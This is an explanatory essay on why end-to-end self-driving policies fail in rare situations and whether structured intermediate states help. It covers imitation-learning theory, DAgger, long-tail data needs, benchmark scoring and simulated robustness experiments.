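# Why end-to-end driving policies fail in unexpected situations, and whether structured intermediate states help

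## What end-to-end driving policies are and how they are tested

An end-to-end driving policy is a learned system, usually a neural network, that turns data from cameras or other sensors into driving commands or a short path for the car to follow. Its developers train it as a whole, with the final driving behaviour as the target. Older, modular systems have separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, and pass defined data between them. End-to-end policies can drive well in ordinary traffic and still fail in situations that are rare in their training data. One proposed remedy is to make the network compute an intermediate state between sensing and acting. This is information with a defined meaning, such as a map of nearby objects or a signal that it is safe to go. Whether it helps is mostly an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on which systems people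 call end-to-end and how they measure driving.

Suppose a lorry on a motorway drops a few planks and a tarpaulin, which unfurls across the lane about sixty metres ahead of a car. In the kind of modular system that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes, the perception module classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds. The planning module picks a path, and the control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

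How a modular driving system responds to a tarpaulin on the road depends largely on how its perception module labels it. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that modular systems commonly reduce moving objects to three-dimensional boxes. Later modules cannot recover anything the boxes leave out, which often includes how uncertain the detection was. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. Perception engineers must first add "ball" to the list of detectable objects. Control engineers must then set one penalty for hitting it in a residential street, where a child may follow, and another on a motorway, where sharp braking may be riskier than hitting the ball. They must do the same for planks, tarpaulins and everything else that can fall off a lorry. However, engineers can debug a modular system. If the car fails to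 brake for planks, they can find out whether perception missed them or the planner gave them too little weight.

A direct-control policy turns an image into a steering command and a speed command (or throttle and brake) many times a second, without producing a list of objects. The network can use cues that no engineer thought of. Tampuu and colleagues mention, for example, a hidden car at night that is revealed by its headlights reflecting off other objects. But if the training recordings contain no falling loads, the network must extrapolate from whatever this scene shares with those recordings. The car may brake because the lorry's brake lights are on, or it may carry straight on. Afterwards, engineers have no record of detected objects to inspect.

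### Learning from recorded driving

Most end-to-end policies learn by imitation. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, developers record what the cameras saw together with what an expert driver did, and then adjust the network until its outputs come close to the expert's. For a policy that outputs steering and speed, and a recording of $N$ frames, training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise

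$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(\hat{s}_i-s_i)^2+\lambda\,(\hat{v}_i-v_i)^2\Big], \qquad (\hat{s}_i,\hat{v}_i)=\pi_\theta(o_i).$$

Here $o_i$ is the sensor data in frame $i$, $s_i$ and $v_i$ are the expert's steering and speed, hats mark the policy's outputs, and $\lambda$ sets how much an error in speed counts relative to an error in steering. Other measures of distance can replace the squares, so *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes the objective with a general loss.

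The formula has no term for collisions or for reaching the destination. Unless the developers add weights, a two-degree steering error gets the same penalty on an empty road as it does beside a cyclist. The formula also averages errors only over frames from the expert's driving.

Reinforcement learning instead lets the policy act, usually in a simulator, and adjusts it to increase a numerical reward for outcomes such as making progress without a collision. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step recipe, in which imitation produces a competent baseline policy and reinforcement learning then trains it further on rare, high-consequence cases.

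### ALVINN and PilotNet

Direct control dates back to at least 1988, when *ALVINN* (Pomerleau) described a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a video image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range finder, and passed them through 29 hidden units to 45 output units, each representing a curvature between sharp left and sharp right. It was trained to output the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. Real road images in sufficient variety were hard to collect, so Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial ones. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny weather, at half a metre per second. At a fork, the network could output two widely different directions at once, and the van's steering would oscillate between them. *Rapidly Adapting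 Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that a later version learned from a human driver in under five minutes and drove at up to 20 miles per hour.

PilotNet, from the chip company NVIDIA, is the modern reference point for end-to-end driving. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a nine-layer network with about 250,000 parameters, trained to map the image from one front camera to a steering command by minimizing the squared error against the human driver's steering. The team had collected about 72 hours of driving. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another.

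PilotNet and ALVINN both output only a steering direction. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that PilotNet's developers left the car's speed to its adaptive cruise control. So neither of these two classic examples of direct control determined whether to brake, which is the decision that matters most behind the lorry.

### Three designs under one name

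The term "end-to-end" is increasingly overloaded, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. It refers to at least three designs.

Direct control, as in the PilotNet of 2016, puts no supervised step between the sensor data and the command.

Other networks output a planned path, typically the car's positions over the next few seconds, and a conventional controller works out the steering and braking needed to follow it. PilotNet had moved to this design by 2020. Bojarski and colleagues favour it because the same steering angle produces different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road, and because a single angle doesn't show where the car is heading next. A steering angle is also hard to combine with a separate obstacle detector. A path is easier to check because, before the car moves, other software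 can test whether the path leads to a collision or off the road. However, Guan and colleagues point out that the choice of controller can hide weaknesses in the policy.

The remaining design is a jointly trained network with supervised intermediate outputs. The network detects objects, maps the lanes and forecasts how others will move, and its developers supply correct answers for these tasks as well as for the plan. Unlike in a modular system, training also adjusts the earlier stages to reduce errors in the final plan. UniAD, from 2023, is the usual example. Chen and colleagues stress that an end-to-end system need not be one black box. Most networks of this type also finish with a planned path, so this design overlaps with the previous one, but here some outputs before the path have a defined meaning and their own training targets.

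Most leading research systems of 2025 and 2026 output a planned path, or trajectory, with or without supervised steps before it. Guan and colleagues describe trajectories as the dominant interface in research. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a benchmark study led from Fudan University, lists results for twelve end-to-end systems that drive from sensor data. Eleven of them, including all seven from 2025 or 2026, output a trajectory, and the other outputs control commands.

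Findings about direct control therefore do not automatically apply to current systems. A controller may smooth out a jittery output, and a network that must also locate pedestrians may rely on different cues from one that only copies steering. But changing the output alone probably does not fix failures in unexpected situations. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in performance between policies that output controls and policies that output waypoints, and both kinds usually learn from the same sort of recordings.

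### Distribution shift and the long tail

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those it meets in use. Some shifts come from changes in the car's surroundings. For a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017, Bojarski and colleagues tuned PilotNet on recordings made on the demonstration course during an unusual rainy spell. When the sun came out, the car drove worse. Then the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the course, and the car no longer stayed in its lane. The team fixed both problems by quickly retraining the network on new recordings, but a car can't be retrained in time to handle an unexpected situation on the motorway.

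Other shifts come from the policy's own driving. An expert who keeps to the middle of the lane provides no examples of how to get back from the edge. A policy that drifts a little will soon receive images from the edge, and its errors can compound. Pomerleau warned in 1988 that a network needs examples of recovery as well as of accurate driving. The PilotNet team created such examples by shifting camera images sideways and pairing them with steering that led back to the centre. An early test robot trained this way still drifted off a path after a few tens of metres, until the team also added images that imitated a rotation of the vehicle.

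Road works, accidents ahead, other drivers' mistakes and falling loads are each rare, but there are so many kinds of rare event that together this "long tail" makes up much of the risk. A rare event can be in the training data and still hardly affect the trained policy, because the training objective is an average over all frames. At ten frames per second, the rate at which PilotNet's developers sampled their video, 72 hours of driving comes to about 2.6 million frames. A load that takes five seconds to fall would appear in 50 of them, or roughly one in 52,000. PilotNet's developers also kept only frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, so they would have excluded a human driver's swerve into the next lane to avoid the load.

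### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and simulators

An open-loop test feeds a policy recorded sensor data and compares its output with what the human driver did. Such tests are inexpensive to run and use real images and real traffic, but because the output never moves the car, they cannot measure whether the policy recovers from its own mistakes. They can also penalise good driving. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that could merge into a turning lane now or a little later. Both may be fine, but the policy scores worse if its choice differs from the recorded driver's.

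In a closed-loop test, the policy's commands move the car and so determine what its sensors record next. The results can completely contradict those from tests on recordings. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with event cameras, which register only changes in brightness. Turning the car produces a pattern of these changes, so a network can infer the driver's steering from that pattern without using information about the road. This causes no obvious problem on recordings, but in closed loop the policy fails catastrophically because the pattern now reflects its own steering instead of the driver's.

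The benchmark NAVSIM is one compromise between the two. It uses real recordings to score planned paths for safety and progress, but other road users do not react to the car.

Closed-loop tests on real roads are expensive and risky, so most research uses simulators. The most widely used simulator, CARLA, is synthetic, which means it generates its towns, vehicles and weather from computer models. Researchers can stage any scene they like in it and repeat the scene with one thing changed. But its images do not look quite like the real world, and a result in CARLA may not hold on a real road.

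VISTA, the simulator that Amini and colleagues built, re-renders recorded drives. At each step it calculates where the policy's command would have taken the car, takes the recorded frame closest to that position, projects it into three dimensions and re-renders it from the new viewpoint. PilotNet's developers tested their network with a simpler version of this method. The images come from real roads. Policies that Amini and colleagues trained in VISTA later steered a full-size car without modification. But the method works only near the path the original car took, and *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024), a survey of simulation for wide-angle cameras, still reports obvious visual artefacts in this type of simulator.

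### Route completion, driving score and success rate

Closed-loop results mostly come as three numbers. Route completion is the percentage of a route's distance that the car covers. The driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. Under the current rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the factor is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

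where $n_j$ counts the infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting another vehicle, 0.40 for running a red light. Success rate is stricter. It is the share of routes on which the car reaches its destination within the allotted time and without a traffic violation, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it.

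Suppose a policy drives three routes. It finishes route A cleanly, finishes route B but runs a red light, and hits another car halfway through route C and stays stuck there.

| Route | Route completion | Penalty factor | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 | 100 | yes |
| B | 100% | 1/1.40 = 0.71 | 71.4 | no |
| C | 50% | 1/1.70 = 0.59 | 29.4 | no |
| All three | 83.3% | | 66.9 | 33.3% |

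The same driving comes out as 83, 67 or 33, depending on the measure.

The penalty rule also matters. Older versions of the CARLA leaderboard multiplied the score by a separate factor for every infraction, and entrants worked out that they could score higher by ending a route early than by finishing it. CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 to stop this. Under the old formula, with a factor of 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle, a policy that stopped halfway after one collision would score 30, while one that finished the route with three collisions would score 21.6. Under the new formula, the first would score 29.4 and the second 32.3.

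*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes covering 44 types of interactive scenario, still multiplies its penalties. Bench2Drive's protocol leaves slow driving out of the driving score and reports it separately as efficiency, so the same policy scores higher than it would under CARLA's older rules. Even within one protocol, the measures can rank systems differently. In the results that *Bench2Drive-Plan* lists, DriveDPO has a slightly higher driving score than DriveTransformer (62.0 against 60.2) but completes fewer routes successfully (30.6% against 35.9%).

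## Theory: why small errors grow and rare events are hard to learn

Compounding errors and the long tail both have a mathematical literature, but its assumptions fit driving to very different degrees.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the gap between a behaviour-cloned policy's total penalty and the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a trip consists of $T$ decisions, each with a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy's action at decision $t$ differs from the expert's, in the situations that the expert's driving leads to. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the trip.

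Until the first disagreement, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the car is in a situation the expert could have been in. The probability that the first disagreement comes at decision $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the car may be somewhere the recordings never show, and in the worst case every decision from $t$ to the end costs 1. Adding up over all the points where the first disagreement could fall gives

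$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;\varepsilon T^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a trip, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi^*$ the expert.

If $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and the policy makes ten decisions a second for ten minutes, then $T=6{,}000$. In situations the expert encounters, the policy would disagree with the expert only 0.6 times per trip on average. But $\varepsilon T^2$ is 3,600, which is equivalent to six minutes of the worst possible driving.

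The figure of 3,600 is an upper bound, and the actual cost can approach it only if a single wrong action ruins most of the trip. On an ordinary road, a car that steers slightly too far left can correct itself a tenth of a second later, with the lane markings still in view. For trips longer than about 17 minutes, the bound exceeds the highest possible cost and so gives no information. It also uses an $\varepsilon$ measured in situations the expert usually encounters, so it doesn't cover a trip through a town where the expert never drove.

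Still, some problems do behave this badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example in which the expected number of mistakes, for the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, is about 1,250 out of 6,000. The formula for this number corresponds to a process in which one error makes every later output wrong until another error happens to reverse the effect.

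DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a remedy for small errors that grow. Developers train a policy on the expert's recordings. They then let the policy drive, record the situations it gets into, and have the expert give the right action for each one. They add these examples to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat. At the end, they keep the version that does best on validation.

To see why this helps, imagine that the policy makes the first few decisions of a trip and the expert then takes over. Letting the policy make one more decision adds cost only if it disagrees with the expert at that point. Call the most that one such disagreement can add $u$. Then

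$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;u\,\varepsilon\,T,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. If the expert can always put a mistake right within three seconds, $u$ is at most about 30 and the bound for the ten-minute trip is 18, or less than two seconds of bad driving. But if the wrong action is to pull out in front of a lorry, no expert can undo it. In such cases $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for behaviour cloning. DAgger also needs an expert who can label dangerous situations of the policy's making, which is much easier to arrange in a simulator than on a road.

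### When the growth disappears, and when it is far worse

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under some conditions the dependence on $T$ disappears, even without DAgger. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy according to how improbable it rated the expert's action. With $n$ recorded trips, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the extra cost is at most

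$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward that a trip can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. If all that matters is whether the trip ends in a crash, $R$ is 1 for a ten-minute trip and for an hour. If every decision earns its own reward, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, but not to its square.

This result is compatible with the older one because Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per decision as given, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how many recorded trips it takes to learn. They consider the share of trips on which the policy disagrees with the expert at least once. That share is the same whether the policy or the expert is driving, because both face the same situations until they first disagree. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the policy's shortfall relative to the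 expert stayed level or shrank slightly as the task got longer.

Foster and colleagues assume that the policy reuses the same parameters at every step, as driving networks do. They also assume that some candidate policy matches the expert exactly, which is doubtful if the expert can hear a siren and the network has only cameras. Their best bound applies only to an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, which human drivers do not. With a variable expert and a reward at every decision, the number of trips needed can grow with $T^2$ again. Foster and colleagues think that the instability people report from behaviour cloning probably occurs in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain it.

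The analysis fits steering worst, because it assumes that the policy reproduces the expert's exact action with high probability. That is feasible when a policy chooses from a list, as ALVINN did with its 45 curvatures, but a network that outputs one steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for a simple class of smooth functions. From $n$ perfect examples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the right value, yet the probability of being exactly right is zero, so $\varepsilon$ in the derivation above would be 1.

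They go on to show that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially. A simplified version of their argument has a deviation $x_t$, for instance from the centre of the lane, and a correction $a_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+a_t,\qquad \rho>1,\quad \xi=+1\ \text{or}\ -1.$$

The expert knows the sign $\xi$ and keeps the deviation at zero, so the recordings contain no deviations from which a learner could infer $\xi$. Near zero, any smooth policy acts roughly like $a_t=kx_t$, so each step multiplies the deviation by $k+\rho$ or $k-\rho$, depending on the sign. For any $k$, at least one of these factors has magnitude $\rho$ or more, and with the corresponding sign the deviation grows exponentially.

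The paper's main theorem covers systems that settle down if left alone. Even in these systems, the error of a smooth policy without randomness can be larger in use than on expert data by a factor that grows like $1.05^T$, up to a cap, where $T$ is the number of decisions. At ten decisions a second, that would mean doubling every 1.4 seconds, though the 1.05 comes from the paper's constructed example and is not a property of cars. If the system is unstable when left alone, the factor is $2^T$, and no method that learns only from expert recordings can avoid it. In a simulation of one of the paper's hard systems, random inputs did better than every learned policy. Behaviour cloning performed worse in use as training went on, even though its error on held-out recordings fell.

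A smooth network that outputs one steering angle, like PilotNet, fits these assumptions better than it fits those of Foster and colleagues. But the theorem also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, and engineers know how a car responds to steering. A policy that outputs a path and leaves the steering to a conventional controller uses that knowledge, so the worst case may well not apply to it. It is harder to know how other drivers will respond. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that their construction no longer produces the worst case if the policy commits to several actions at a time or samples its actions in a suitable way. Ordinary behaviour cloning is enough if the expert reliably corrects deviations and the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

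These papers give good reason to include deviations and recoveries in the training data, but they don't show how fast errors grow in a real car.

### Training on recovery

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale did this at Waymo, the self-driving company, in *ChauffeurNet* (2018). Their network planned a path from a top-down picture instead of camera images. A separate perception system drew the road, the traffic lights and other road users (as boxes) in that picture. When the network was trained only to imitate about 60 days of driving, some 26 million examples, the car still hit parked vehicles or got stuck behind ones it could have passed.

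To create examples of recovery, the team took recorded paths, moved the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the new position and back to the original route. Some of the new paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so the team added penalties for both. During training, a perturbed example counted for a tenth as much as a real one.

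In 20 simulated approaches to a bend, with the car starting off-centre and at an angle, the network trained by pure imitation never recovered. With the perturbed paths added to training, it recovered in half of the cases, those with lower starting speeds. Two versions that also used the penalties and put less weight on imitation recovered every time. The better of these hit a parked car in 10% of another 20 tests, while the other versions each did so in about half. On recorded driving, however, this version matched the expert's path less closely than the pure imitation network did.

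ChauffeurNet took a structured intermediate state as its input, in the form of a drawing of the scene. Errors still compounded, but the structured input made it easier to create training examples in which the car was off course, because moving a box in a drawing is much easier than working out what a camera would have recorded from half a metre to the left.

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives from camera images. About 80% of SimLingo's failed routes on Bench2Drive involved collisions, and its original training data contained hardly any near misses. The expert was a driving program that reads the positions of other road users directly from the CARLA simulator.

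The researchers collected data in two runs. In one, the policy drove until it crashed or broke a traffic rule, and the expert then took over. They kept the expert's recovery and the moments before the failure, labelling those moments with a plan that should have avoided it. In the other run, the expert took over earlier, at the point where braking alone would no longer prevent a collision but some other manoeuvre still would. To find that point, the software simulated candidate plans a short way ahead, including sideways shifts and, at junctions, slowing without stopping. The expert also had to ignore road users outside the policy's field of view, because the policy could not learn to react to them. This produced about 51,000 samples, which the researchers mixed with the original data for further training.

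| Test in CARLA | Measure | SimLingo | RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Driving score | 85.1 | 90.1 |
| Bench2Drive | Success rate | 67.3% | 73.3% |
| Longest6 v2 | Driving score | 22 | 45 |
| Longest6 v2 | Route completion | 70% | 83% |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar scenes | Success rate | 55.0% | 63.0% |

The driving score doubled on Longest6 v2, where routes are about ten times as long as on Bench2Drive. This is consistent with compounding errors, but penalties also accumulate over a long route, so any drop in infractions would raise the score a lot there. Leaving out the earlier takeovers hurt performance the most, lowering the success rate on Bench2Drive by 7.7 points.

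Fail2Drive tests policies with objects and arrangements absent from their training. When something blocked the whole road, the retrained policy slowed down and stopped, whereas SimLingo often drove into the obstacle. Zhong and colleagues' post-training routes included no such scenario, so some of what the policy learned about avoiding collisions did transfer. But the gain of eight points is only about three times the standard deviation of 2.6 across three training runs. TF++, which uses a laser scanner and had no recovery training, reached 61.1%. All of these tests were in simulation, and the software that checked the candidate plans assumed that other road users would carry on as before.

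### How much driving a rare event takes

DAgger can only correct mistakes in situations that come up while the policy is driving. Suppose an event happens once per million kilometres. Collecting 100 examples takes 100 million kilometres on average, or about 117 million for a 95% chance of getting that many. At an average of 50 km/h, 100 million kilometres is 2 million hours, or about 228 years, of non-stop driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each on the road for ten hours a day, would cover that distance in 200 days.

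A large company can therefore collect about 100 examples of such an event. However, at ten frames a second, the fleet would record 72 billion frames. If each event lasts five seconds, the 100 examples take up 5,000 frames, or one in 14.4 million, and someone or something has to find them. If a tenth of the events happen at night, there are only ten night-time examples. The same driving also yields about 100 examples of every other equally common event, but collecting that many examples of an event ten times rarer takes a billion kilometres.

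Even that may be optimistic, because it assumes that 100 examples are as useful for a very rare event as for a less rare one. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that they are less useful for the rarer event. Both authors work at Mobileye, which has a commercial interest in the question because it sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

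Their argument is about signal and noise. Let a rare kind of example have probability $p$, and let the network learn from $m$ examples, one at a time. The rare examples all push the relevant parameter in the same direction, so their combined effect is proportional to $pm$. The common examples have more than one right answer, as with the choice of when to merge, but the recording shows only one. Each of them pushes the network towards whichever answer happened to come up. These pushes cancel out on average, but they leave a random drift of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the input. The ratio of signal to noise is then

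$$\frac{pm}{\sqrt{m/d}}=p\sqrt{md},\qquad\text{so learning needs}\quad m\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

Learning an event that is ten times rarer takes 100 times as much data, which contains ten times as many examples of the event. If the $i$-th most common kind of event has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, the data needed to reduce the share of events not yet learned to $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{-2\beta/(\beta-1)}$. Halving that share takes 16 times as much data when $\beta=2$ and about 1,000 times as much when $\beta=1.25$.

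I would not put much weight on these exact figures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe their result as a fundamental limit, but they analyse only a network with one hidden layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent. They present $\beta=1.25$ as an example of a heavy tail and don't measure it from driving data. More importantly, the right answers for the rare examples in their model are arbitrary, so nothing the network learns about one rare case helps with another. In driving, by contrast, a policy that has learned to brake for a fallen ladder may need little more training to brake for a fallen wardrobe.

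The general argument that driving actions provide a weak training signal is more convincing. In the companion post *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that an important detail may not affect the driver's action. If a half-hidden pedestrian stays on the pavement and the driver carries on, a policy that copies the driving learns nothing about pedestrians from that frame unless it must also mark the pedestrian's position. The post lists such extra tasks, including maps and object tracking, among the ways to strengthen the signal.

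### The case for intermediate labels

Ten years earlier, in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) made the stronger claim that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than training on meaningful parts.

They first consider how to check a finished system. Suppose it may fail in at most a share $\epsilon$ of situations. If its true failure rate is $2\epsilon$, a tester needs $1/(2\epsilon)$ examples on average to see one failure. With far fewer examples, nobody can tell an acceptable system from one that fails twice as often as allowed. Checking an end-to-end system therefore takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ examples, and they expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

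Now suppose that the system has separate modules, and that it hits another vehicle only if several things go wrong together. The camera module misses the vehicle, for instance, the radar module misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Let there be $k$ such conditions with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, and let each be at most $c$ times as likely when the earlier ones hold. Then

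$$P(\text{all hold})\;\le\;c^k\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k.$$

For three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and $c=1.1$, the result is about $1.3\times10^{-18}$. By their formula, about 16 million examples in which none of the three conditions occurs would be enough to establish this with 95% confidence. Testing the whole system directly would take about $10^{18}$ examples.

The result depends mostly on $c$. Both modules could miss a tarpaulin on the road, since it may fit none of the camera module's classes and may reflect little radar. If the radar module misses one in a hundred of the objects that the camera module misses, rather than one in a million, $c$ is 10,000. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that a vehicle in a dangerous position is no harder to detect than others, because it is close and because odd vehicles are more often at the roadside. Their 2026 post includes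 a counterexample, a motorcyclist who has fallen off and is lying in the road.

Their bound for the whole system is twice the sum of the modules' failure probabilities, plus the probability that the system fails although every module has worked properly. They take this last term to be close to zero, since it should cover only events like a bursting tyre. But if no module is responsible for tarpaulins, hitting one would also fall under this term.

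Later work in learning theory partly supports both sides. It concerns models that apply the same learned step repeatedly, as a language model does when it reasons in writing, so it applies to driving only by analogy. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that when the training data include every intermediate step, the number of examples needed does not depend on the number of steps, provided that a single step is learnable. When the data include only the final answer, the number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of steps, but no faster. Intermediate labels therefore have an advantage, but a much smaller one than the exponential gap of 2016.

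Learning an intermediate step can also take more examples than learning the final answer directly. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which a single step takes arbitrarily many examples to learn, while the final answer takes none because it is the same whatever the step is. Driving probably has similar cases. Telling a tarpaulin from a sheet of plastic might take thousands of labelled images, even though the right action may be the same for both.

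### The case against a fixed interface

Whatever perception leaves out is lost to the planner, and a simple inequality expresses the cost. Let $O$ be the sensor data, $S=g(O)$ the description that perception passes on, and $W$ the true state of the world. For any cost $C$,

$$\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(W,\pi(S))\big]\;\ge\;\min_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(W,\pi'(O))\big],$$

because any plan based on $S$ is also a plan based on $O$. The description can therefore never improve on the best possible plan, and it is harmless only if it keeps everything that the best action depends on.

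Suppose the interface has classes for cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and perception leaves out everything else. An empty motorway and a motorway with a tarpaulin across the lane then give the same $S$, so the planner must do the same thing in both cases. Since the road is nearly always empty, the best plan given $S$ is to drive on. Neither a better planner nor more training data for the planner can change this. An end-to-end policy at least receives the pixels that show the tarpaulin.

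Perception might instead classify the tarpaulin as the nearest match it knows and report a stationary car. The prediction module would then forecast that the "car" will stay still, and the planner might brake hard with a lorry close behind. Neither the prediction module nor the planner has malfunctioned, but the original error has passed through both. Guan and colleagues add that developers often train each module on its own target, which has little to do with planning. A detector's score may fall as much for missing a distant parked car as for missing something in the vehicle's own lane.

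Errors in a chain also add up. If four modules each handle 99.9% of situations correctly and any one error spoils the plan, the chain fails in about 0.4% of situations. The multiplication that makes the 2016 result favourable applies only to modules that back each other up, such as a camera and a radar that both look for vehicles. Perception, prediction and planning instead depend on each other. Real systems contain both arrangements, so we cannot determine from the theory alone which effect is larger.

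The information-loss argument also has a weakness, because it concerns the best possible policy rather than one trained on a finite set of recordings. A trained policy may drive over the tarpaulin even when it is visible in the camera image, because the policy has seen too few similar objects or relies on a shortcut such as the behaviour of the car in front. A narrower input can then be easier to learn from, even though it contains less information.

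The argument is also much weaker against a broad interface than against a narrow one. If perception outputs which parts of the road are occupied, regardless of by what, the planner can avoid a tarpaulin even if perception has no category for tarpaulins. Jointly trained networks can also pass the planner their general image features alongside the labelled outputs, so using labels doesn't have to lose information. But the planner could then rely on the image features alone, and only experiments can show whether it uses the labelled outputs.

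## Experiments that change scene, weather, light and speed

A policy trained on summer days in the countryside may drive badly in a city, at night or in snow. A single average over these tests doesn't show which change made the driving worse, so *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) measures the effects of the changes separately and in combination. The policies it tests output steering and throttle directly.

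### Changing exactly k factors

Mallak and Maalouf describe a driving environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). For a training environment $e$ and a test environment $e'$, the number of changes is

$$k=\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}[e_j\neq e'_j],$$

where each term is 1 if factor $j$ differs and 0 if it doesn't. The main training environment was a rural road in summer, in dry daylight, with other cars. The same kind of road at night is one change away, and a city at night with animals is three. Winter snow counts as two changes, because season and weather both differ.

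The tests ran in VISTA, the simulator that re-renders recorded drives. Each policy drove 100 times in each environment. Each drive lasted at most 200 steps at 30 frames a second, or just under seven seconds, and ended early if the car hit something or left its lane. That is long enough to reveal that a policy cannot hold its lane at night, but too short for errors to build up as they might on a long trip.

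Three types of network were trained from scratch on the same 14 recorded drives. A fully connected network links every pixel of a shrunken image to every unit in its first layer. A convolutional network, like PilotNet, slides small filters across the image, so it responds to a lane marking in much the same way wherever the marking appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. In the changed environments, the average success rate was 36.9% for the fully connected network, 40.4% for the convolutional network and 57.2% for the transformer.

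| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 17 ms |
| Transformer on DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer on CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
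| Transformer on BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

Without pretrained features, the single-frame convolutional network and transformer both succeeded on every drive in the training environment. The first change to that environment caused most of the drop in their success. Averaged over the policies, moving from rural to urban roads lowered success by about 31%, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by about 10%, and adding rain lowered it by about 7%.

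Combining changes did not add their separate effects together. Switching to both city and night lowered success by 28.6%, less than either change alone, whereas switching from spring days to summer nights lowered it by 81%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore some of the edges that darkness hides. But their BLIP-2 policy succeeded on 60.6% of city drives in dry daylight, 80.7% in rain and 84.8% at night, and rain and darkness are unlikely to make a city easier to drive in. The dry daylight tests probably used harder streets, since VISTA depends on recordings, which can show different streets in each condition.

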